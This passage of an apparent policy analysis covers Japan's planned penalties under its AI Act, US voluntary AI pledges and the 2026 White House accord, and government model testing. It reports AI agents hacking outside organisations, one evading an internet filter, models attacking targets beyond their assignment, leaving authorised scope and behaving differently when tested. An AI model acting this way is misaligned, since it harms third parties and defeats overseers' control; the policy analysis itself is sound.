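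It is unclear whether either request formally counted as a measure under Article 16, but this made little difference to the companies. The article sets no procedure for opening an investigation and no deadline for a reply, and a ministry can issue guidance on matters within its responsibilities without citing the Act. X risked no legal consequences by staying silent, whether or not Article 16 applied.

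### Pressure for a stronger law

In April 2026 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's AI panel recommended that the government consider penalties for companies that fail to follow guidelines under the Act. CoinGeek, citing South Korean press reports, writes that the panel found it difficult for authorities to act against companies that ignored requests for information or failed to deal with harmful outputs. The panel also wanted action against businesses that repeatedly produce material infringing copyright, and mandatory transparency about training data. These proposals reflect the complaints about Sora 2 and Grok.

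On 19 May the Liberal Democratic Party (自由民主党) published its second AI white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026). In one section, the party argues that the debate should move from how strict regulation should be to how the state can design trust. That slogan could justify almost any policy, but it let the party support penalties without appearing to have abandoned its aim of promoting AI.

Meanwhile, the government had begun to worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks, a greater danger than copied anime characters. Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The Financial Services Agency, which supervises Japan's banks, formed a joint group with the industry to prepare for the risk. The agency can inspect banks, but no Japanese authority had comparable powers over Anthropic.

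Then, in June, the United States government required Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Taira, by then a former minister, told Nippon.com that countries that import oil could last for months if the Strait of Hormuz closed, but that access to Fable 5 would end at once if Washington ordered Anthropic to switch it off. He also thought Japanese companies would find it extremely hard to compete directly with the largest foreign models. Japan was therefore considering how to make demands of companies whose products it might soon depend on.

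The cabinet adopted a new national AI plan on 14 July, committing itself to actively and continuously review the system, including the Act. The Act already required the government to examine how it was working and to take any necessary measures.

### What the working group heard

The Cabinet Office gave the review to a seven-member working group, which first met on 28 October. Its chair was Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo. The other members were two other professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), an article from the little-known news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞), summarises the minutes and papers for the first two meetings.

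According to the minutes, one member thought that voluntary information gathering under Article 16 worked in some places and not in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. The minutes also record doubt about whether officials could use Article 16 to ask about a harm that was only likely, since it refers to cases in which someone has already infringed people's rights. This is a serious defect in a law on frontier AI, where the most useful information is what a developer learns in testing before anyone is hurt.

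Japan's reliance on existing law left a further gap. The statutes that govern banks, hospitals and other industries apply mostly to the use of AI and do not cover the stage when a developer builds a model and experiments with it. A hospital regulator can require a hospital to protect its network, but it has no authority over how a foreign laboratory tests a model before release.

Members also had doubts about more regulation. Some wanted to leave risks to privacy law and industry law where those laws were adequate. Others worried that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them, or that Japanese companies would bear the burden alone if the government failed to enforce the rules abroad. The minutes do not name the speakers, so readers cannot tell how many of these points came from the business members.

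At the second meeting, on 11 November, the group heard from six companies: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. Officials asked each company how it assessed AI risks, what it was doing about them, and what binding or non-binding rules it considered necessary. The Cabinet Office had not published the companies' presentations by 12 November.

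### The four-part draft

Officials presented their own draft at the same meeting. They separated AI systems above a certain level of performance from all others, and specified risks from all other risks. They saw a strong need for binding law only where a high-performance system poses a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover the other three combinations.

The draft for the binding part had four elements:

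- companies that meet the criteria must take measures to keep their AI safe against the specified risks;
- they must report to the state, so that it can collect information on those risks;
- the state may recommend measures to a company that falls short;
- the state may issue an order if necessary, with a penalty for disobeying it.

Officials proposed starting with companies that provide AI as a service. They believed that no industry statute covered these companies, while criminal law and industry law already covered much of what users might do wrong.

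The working group's questions to companies concerned cyberattacks and terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Those risks are much graver than the ones that exposed the weakness of guidance a year earlier. Because the draft covers specified risks, copyright infringement and sexualised images would stay largely under the existing arrangements if the final law follows it. A company that ignored questions about a tool like Grok might still face no AI-specific penalty, even though such silence helped persuade the ruling party that the Act was too weak.

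### The outline of 27 November

The group received a fuller draft on 18 November, and the government's strategy panel outlined the bill on 27 November. The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

| | Act of 2025 | Outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-performance services with enough users in Japan |
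| Main duty | Cooperate with government policy | Take safety measures and report serious incidents |
| Powers of officials | Investigate, guide and advise | Demand reports, make recommendations, issue orders |
| Penalty | None | For defying an order or a demand for a report |

The Argentine news site Infobae gives the most detail, much of it from another site, Startup Fortune's, description of the draft. Companies would have to block answers that help people carry out cyberattacks or the kinds of terrorism listed above, and notify the state when they detected serious harm or a concrete risk of it. According to the draft, some providers had not cooperated with past inquiries, but voluntary compliance would remain the general rule. A Seoul newspaper reported that companies would also need to verify who was using models with strong hacking abilities.

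Japanese reports emphasised different dangers. Jiji focused on cyberattacks and thought the government had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Kyodo's report, relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on 29 November, presented the bill as a response to AI escaping human control. *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, from the Vietnamese state broadcaster VOV, also includes malfunctions of the AI itself among the incidents that companies would have to report.

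### Why the penalty comes last

Under the outline, officials would first recommend a correction. If the company ignored the recommendation without a valid reason, they would issue an order, and they could seek a penalty only if the company disobeyed it. A company could also face a penalty for defying a demand for a report, but not simply for having weak safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) reported the same limit in the draft of 18 November.

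One reason for this design is that nobody can yet define adequate safety measures precisely enough to punish their absence. Officials plan to put the technical detail in guidelines that they can revise as models change. Fining a company for not meeting such a standard would be hard to defend, particularly if the standard had changed between training and release. An order is much clearer because it specifies what one company must do and by when.

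Officials also seem to want information more than punishment. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister who opened the working group, said the rules were meant to ensure that the state could gather information about AI when necessary or in an emergency. A penalty for ignoring a demand for a report directly serves that purpose. Such a penalty would have changed X's position in January 2026 if the subject had fallen within the law.

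The sequence follows the lower half of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid but not the top, since the published accounts mention no power to suspend a service. The amended Act also would not penalize a developer for a first failure if it obeyed the order that followed, even if its weak safeguards had led to an attack on a hospital. At the first meeting, members raised the possibility of emergency orders and of punishing a breach without first issuing an order. The outline apparently rejects direct punishment, at least for now.

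Japan's privacy law shows where this approach can lead. For years, companies that broke it generally faced criminal penalties only if they continued after the privacy commission had ordered them to stop. In July 2026 parliament added a surcharge that the commission can impose for the breach itself, according to Mondaq's *Amendments To The Act On The Protection Of Personal Information Promulgated*. The surcharge applies only if the company received money for the conduct and failed to take reasonable care, the harm is significant, and more than 1,000 people are affected. But parliament evidently decided that penalizing only disobedience was not enough when a company could profit from the original breach. AI developers can also profit by releasing a model before they have finished testing it.

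The size of the penalty is also undecided. The Nikkei newspaper reported that fines could reach 100 million yen, or about 627,000 dollars. The official text contains no figure and would base the level on other Japanese laws on digital services. Nikkei's figure is plausible because companies that defy an order under the privacy law have faced the same maximum fine since 2020. Such a fine would be negligible for a large AI developer. The order itself might matter more, since a company that openly defied one could lose Japanese government and corporate customers.

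### Reaching companies abroad

Most of the likely targets have their headquarters outside Japan, but the outline covers them if they serve Japanese users. Coverage would depend on both how powerful a service is and its use in Japan. A service with no intended users in Japan and no other connection to the country would fall outside the law. The outline names no companies, but Infobae cites a list of possible targets that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

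Extending the law to foreign companies is easier than enforcing it against them. OpenAI and Anthropic have Japanese subsidiaries, which took part in the November hearing, so officials know where to send a demand and could perhaps collect a fine from the subsidiaries' assets. But the subsidiaries may not control the models or hold the records that officials want. A developer with no office in Japan could ignore both the order and the fine. Blocking its service would be the most effective response, but that would hurt the Japanese companies that use it, and Taira's comparison with oil suggests that a government might be reluctant to do so.

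Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are also a problem. Members of the working group mentioned models whose developer nobody can identify, which leaves no provider to report an incident. The government could pursue a company that offers the model as a service in Japan, but it could not recall the copies already on people's computers.

The amended law would still give the government more leverage over companies that want to stay in Japan. A head office is more likely to answer a legal demand than a voluntary questionnaire, and its lawyers can justify the disclosure to shareholders. Officials could also cooperate with foreign regulators. In early November the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told an AI security conference organised by the French government that Japan was revising its laws, and the digital minister spoke of sharing risk assessments through the safety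 institute.

### What remains undecided

The threshold for "high-performance" AI will determine who has to comply. Officials compared the European Union's law, which presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), with American state laws that use 10^26. Training computation is easy to measure, but members expected developers to need less of it over time for the same abilities, so they also wanted to test what models can do. The number of Japanese users that would bring a service under the law is also undecided.

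The government has not yet set a deadline for reporting incidents. The draft cites California's general limit of 15 days and the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois laws due to take effect in 2027. After a cyberattack, a warning that takes two weeks may reach other hospitals too late. But if the deadline is very short, companies may still know little about the cause and send reports of limited use.

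Nikkei expected officials to gain the power to inspect the premises of companies with weak safeguards. The outline only proposes to examine whether they need that power and, if so, how to limit it and protect trade secrets. Without inspections, the state would depend on what companies chose to put in their reports, although it could punish them for refusing to report. The safety institute might carry out technical investigations, but developers' engineers may speak less freely to an institute that supplies evidence to a regulator than to one that only gives advice.

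The government plans to hold a public consultation and submit the bill in parliament's 2027 ordinary session. Ministers must also agree the details with the governing coalition. Until parliament acts, the 2025 Act remains in force and companies may still decline to answer.

### The case for keeping guidance

Some scholars had good reasons for preferring guidance, and the refusals of 2026 do not disprove all of them. Hiroki Habuka, a Kyoto University professor who previously worked at the economy ministry, argued for guidance in a 2023 essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute. He reasoned that AI changes quickly and its risks depend on how people use it, so a detailed general law may soon be out of date and may restrict harmless uses. He favoured adapting each industry's laws and using guidelines that officials, companies and others revise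 together. Kyoko Yoshinaga, a Japanese scholar of technology law, has emphasised that Japanese companies tend to follow non-binding rules because they care about their reputation.

Both arguments are strongest for the thousands of Japanese companies that put AI into ordinary products. Those companies deal with the same ministries for decades, and many already operate under industry statutes. A general system of orders and fines might add paperwork without making anyone safer. Government spending also gives officials some influence, because a company that hopes for funding has reason to take guidelines seriously. A supplementary budget under the Takaichi government included 189.5 billion yen for AI research and use.

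The case is weaker for the few foreign companies that build frontier models. They have shorter relationships with Japanese ministries and less to lose from a bad reputation in Tokyo. But guidance still lets the government respond within days, as the Cabinet Office did over Sora 2. Parliament, by comparison, will have taken well over a year to amend the Act if it passes the bill in 2027. Companies may also share more in confidence when their answers cannot lead to a fine.

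The outline accepts much of this reasoning. It keeps guidance for most AI and most risks, leaves technical requirements to guidelines, and starts with a recommendation even in binding cases. The remaining disagreement is over what officials should be able to do when a frontier developer refuses. Defenders of guidance have no strong answer here, because concern for its reputation gives a company little reason to answer a question the public never learns it received.

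The proposal partly supports both Haley and Upham. Officials asked for coercive powers once companies stopped answering, as Haley's account of weak ministries would predict. The outline also leaves every decision to enforce with the state, which fits Upham's account of officials who want to keep control.

### Injured people under the new proposal

None of the four elements in the November draft gives an injured person a right to sue or directs penalty money to victims. A hospital that suffered an AI-assisted attack would still have to rely on the Civil Code and other general law. Developers' incident reports to the government might help the hospital prove what went wrong, if a court or an official let the hospital see them.

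The government is considering compensation separately. On 24 November, three days before the outline, a panel of twelve experts, also chaired by Shishido, began discussing liability and relief for damage involving AI. Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* explains that the panel's immediate concern is AI agents, systems that carry out several tasks on a simple instruction. If an agent buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel booking, current law does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer should pay. Patients would face the same uncertainty in a more serious case, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. The panel hopes to report as early as June 2027.

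## Company pledges to governments, from 2023 to the White House accord of 2026

Most of the developers that Japan hopes to reach are American, and the US government has relied heavily on pledges. Since 2023, leading companies have made three important sets of pledges, two to the White House and one at an international summit in Seoul, and all three are soft law.

### The White House commitments of 2023

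In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect their model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-made sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they agreed to research social risks and use AI on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

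O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the pledges did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that stayed just behind the leaders could keep releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. In September the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

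President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments. Leaving them in place required nothing of the new administration, because no agency had the job of monitoring them.

### Scoring sixteen companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator.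 They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Nine other companies | 37–53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53 per cent. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The forum publishes technical reports partly to help members meet voluntary commitments, so it may have raised their scores. But its members also have the largest safety teams and the most to publish, which may explain their scores too. Apple's low score is less damning because the company had signed only five months before the cut-off.

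Differences between commitments are more revealing. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the American AI safety institute test their models. Companies met 34 per cent of the indicators on rewards for reporting flaws, and eight companies scored zero. Model-weight security had the lowest average, 17 per cent, with eleven companies scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but its counts for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Labelling had the highest average, 92 per cent, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly received the points automatically. The other half averaged 84 per cent.

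A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate document. It does not show that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. High scores can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even where other conduct undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers also had to decide what vague phrases such as "advancing privacy" required.

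The study cannot show whether the pledges changed anything, because it has no comparison with what the companies would have done without them. OpenAI could have reached its 83 per cent even if its pledge had no effect. Wang and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that companies report, six months after signing, what they did about each commitment and whether they changed their conduct to do it.

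### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were easier to check. Sixteen companies, including developers from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

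Anyone could check whether a framework existed by the deadline, but the companies chose their own thresholds and decided whether a model had crossed one. They promised to explain how outsiders such as governments and academics were involved in that assessment, but gave none of them a veto.

Two episodes in 2025 show what happened when companies missed their promises. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft framework at the time of the Paris summit. It missed its own three-month deadline for finishing it and published the final version in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was honouring them. The dispute went no further because no official body existed to decide who was right.

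By December 2025, twenty companies had signed the commitments. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by then. Later counts are a weaker measure of voluntary compliance, because a California law has required large frontier developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026.

The quality of the frameworks is a separate problem. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, compares the twelve frameworks with risk-management practice in industries where accidents can kill people. On 65 criteria, the companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from each of its rivals would have scored 52 per cent. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, but even the highest-scoring company lacked measures that a competitor had already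 adopted.

A company can publish a good framework and follow it without being accountable to anyone. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, defines accountability more strictly. Outsiders must be able to observe what the company does, and a competent body must be able to make it justify itself and impose consequences. The scoring studies address only the first condition. Rost compares six arrangements for overseeing AI, from rules on sentencing software to the European Union's AI law, and considers developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. The sample includes them because, in practice, they govern the most capable systems. Rost was the only rater and accepts that other analysts might disagree, but the judgment that the commitments are weakly designed is hard to dispute.

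Rost also points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A company could therefore disclose everything it knows and still leave outsiders unsure how a model would behave in use, which is a problem for any pledge that depends on auditors.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had gone further than most developers. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models if it did not have the required safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised to publish roadmaps of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks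 of its models.

Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful competitors would set the pace, and the public might end up less safe. The company also argued that politics had turned against regulation, that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that it could not meet some of the strictest requirements by itself. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

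This argument has some force, because pausing alone is expensive for a company and may do little for anyone else. That is why firms sometimes ask for a rule that also binds their rivals. OpenAI had already reserved similar freedom in its April 2025 framework, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Chris Painter of METR took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build gradually without setting off an alarm. The new condition is also hard for outsiders to apply, because Anthropic judges the size of its own lead. The company already had competitors in 2023, when it made the original promise. Anthropic openly explained the change, but people who had relied on the promise, including officials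 who cited such policies as a reason to delay legislation, could not hold the company to it.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work within six months of the February change, even though the change might have led readers to expect no more pauses.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for several weeks. On 7 August OpenAI stopped internal work on its new model, Astra, that did not meet tighter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement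 learning aimed at deployment. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

OpenAI announced another, broader pause after an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot on 20 September. It stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. At the end of the month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

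These decisions are the best evidence for voluntary restraint. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without an order from any official, even though delaying a flagship model loses money and gives rivals an opening. This suggests that AI developers will sometimes accept serious losses without compulsion. The companies also acted within days or weeks, faster than any legislature could have.

But the pauses came only after agents had attacked outside organisations or escaped their limits, and the companies had strong reasons of their own to stop, since a developer that cannot control its agents risks its own systems and its customers' trust. Outside pressure was also growing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes increasingly aggressive investigations of alleged harms by state attorneys general, federal regulators,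 congressional committees and private plaintiffs. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the restraint came from conscience or written safety policies, and how much from fear of action by the authorities or a court.

The companies also decided which work to stop and when they had done enough to restart it. The public learned about several of the pauses only after they had begun or ended. OpenAI could release one Astra model in September and shelve the next a few weeks later without anyone else's agreement. Both decisions may have been right, but a government that disagreed could not have used a pledge to change them.

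In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not choose the order's scope, and the company's earlier promises were irrelevant. Such orders can also go wrong, since officials may know less about the risk than the developer does.

In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow the release of new models until safeguards caught up. According to Nautilus's *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, he thought the most effective way was to regulate every American frontier developer, with compulsory transparency, outside audits and evaluators based permanently inside the companies. Altman agreed that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right." The competition argument from February had become a reason for common rules. But common restraint without a law is legally risky, and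 Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI, with six technology executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended but did not sign. Both companies had made the 2023 commitments.

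The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of control. First, the company must monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to stop the models from hacking other systems. Second, an internal team must check that the monitoring works and fix any problems. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from both the internal team and the external reviewer, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

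The 2023 commitments left it unclear who inside or outside a company was responsible for checking compliance. The accord improves on them in this respect by assigning the job to an auditor and named parts of the company. However, the company hires the auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will also help set the criteria for their own audits.

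The board committee's members can ask hard questions and may be able to delay a release, but the committee is a weak check because they are part of the company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so directors who defied him could lose their seats. An auditor who discovered a dangerous model could fulfill the accord by telling only the board, because nothing in the four layers requires anyone to tell the government, other companies or the public.

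MercoPress's *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that companies face no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against one that falsely advertised an independent audit. Such a case would punish the false claim and would not apply to a company that openly abandoned the accord. A court might also treat a broken pledge as evidence of negligence, though the accord gives nobody a right to sue.

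Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, objected that it leaves terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. The psychologist Gary Marcus noted that it does not mention the slowdown Amodei and others had requested two weeks earlier. Zuckerberg called it "a start". Amodei signed it but told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion.

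Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, see the accord as a possible step towards regulation, because its text leaves open that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four steps into law. But El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the president ruled out federal AI regulation, even though some industry leaders had asked for it. A company that breaks the accord therefore has less reason to fear a new federal rule than Ayres and Braithwaite's theory would recommend. The threat of regulation remains, however, because Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with similar requirements, and several states already have their own laws.

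### From a signature to deadlines

On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The announcement gave it no role in enforcing the accord. After its first meeting, in mid-October, Clayton said the task force had agreed a "protocol and path" for ensuring that companies kept their promises, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). It also asked the president's science advisers to examine the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

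The companies accepted dates for several steps at a meeting with task force members on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

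Dates make the accord much easier to monitor. A journalist can ask every company on 1 January who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be embarrassing. But the order is odd, because auditors could start work a month before the companies have agreed on the minimum standards for the audits. None of the milestones requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The White House has shown little interest in publicity either. In August it declined to release the framework for evaluating models that it had reviewed with the developers, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

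The task force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should have in regulating AI. Its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. The companies' last deadline falls a day or so earlier, so Clayton and his colleagues will have to write most of their recommendations before they know whether the companies have met it.

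## Voluntary testing and incident disclosure in Britain, the United States and Australia

The White House accord relies on auditors that the companies will hire. Government testers are more independent. They have examined frontier models in Britain and the United States for about two years, but only with the developers' permission. Governments have also relied largely on developers to tell them when a model has caused trouble. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department went beyond voluntary arrangements by restricting two Anthropic models under export law. Six days later an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare website in Australia, and the Australian government did not learn of it for twelve weeks.

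### How government testers obtain access

Britain's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the government's science department, and no statute lets it demand access to a model. At a summit at Bletchley Park that month, leading developers agreed to government testing, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had not given the institute access to models before release. Access improved later in 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain has since signed memoranda of understanding with several developers. The one with OpenAI, from July 2025, is not legally binding.

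The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research, and work in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

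Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so testers can find out what a model could do for someone who got past its protections. They could not easily learn this from the public product. This access is probably the most valuable thing cooperation provides, and a company would be reluctant to give it to an agency it expected to fight in court.

Neither body can delay a release. If testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer decides what to do. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, comes closest to creating a waiting period. In it, Trump asked officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.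 The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough at hacking to be covered. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The White House declined to release its voluntary AI testing framework in August. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it also did not disclose the testing metrics or the start date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A hospital deciding whether to trust a tested model therefore cannot know what the test involved.

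### What the testers have published

In April 2026 the British institute published its test results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking abilities. The model succeeded at 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level security tasks. It was also the first model to complete a long simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected organisation.

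Anthropic had made dramatic claims about Mythos Preview, and a reputation for exceptional power can frighten people but also help sell a model. The institute's report let outsiders check those claims against tests that Anthropic had not run.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra bear more directly on control. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs without being told to, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These were supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. The testers had switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking, so ordinary customers would not face the same rate.

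The institute published the figures on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI may have known the results earlier and acted on them. But until then, customers had to decide whether to adopt the model without seeing the results, and the institute had no power to stop a release it considered premature.

The American centre has told the public less. Its best-known report, from 2025, assessed models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone can download these models, so the centre needed no company's permission to test them. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety evaluations. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, a November Associated Press story in La Nación, the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's,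 and no permanent head. One director had lost the job within days and the next had resigned within months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics quoted in that story feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, but an agency that cannot give orders relies heavily on its credibility, and outsiders struggle to trust results they cannot read. The centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has not changed its powers.

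### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the British institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

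Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told officials (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to let foreign nationals anywhere in the world use either model without a licence and threatening criminal and civil penalties. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) describes a copy of the letter that Bloomberg obtained.

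The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the restriction covered even foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

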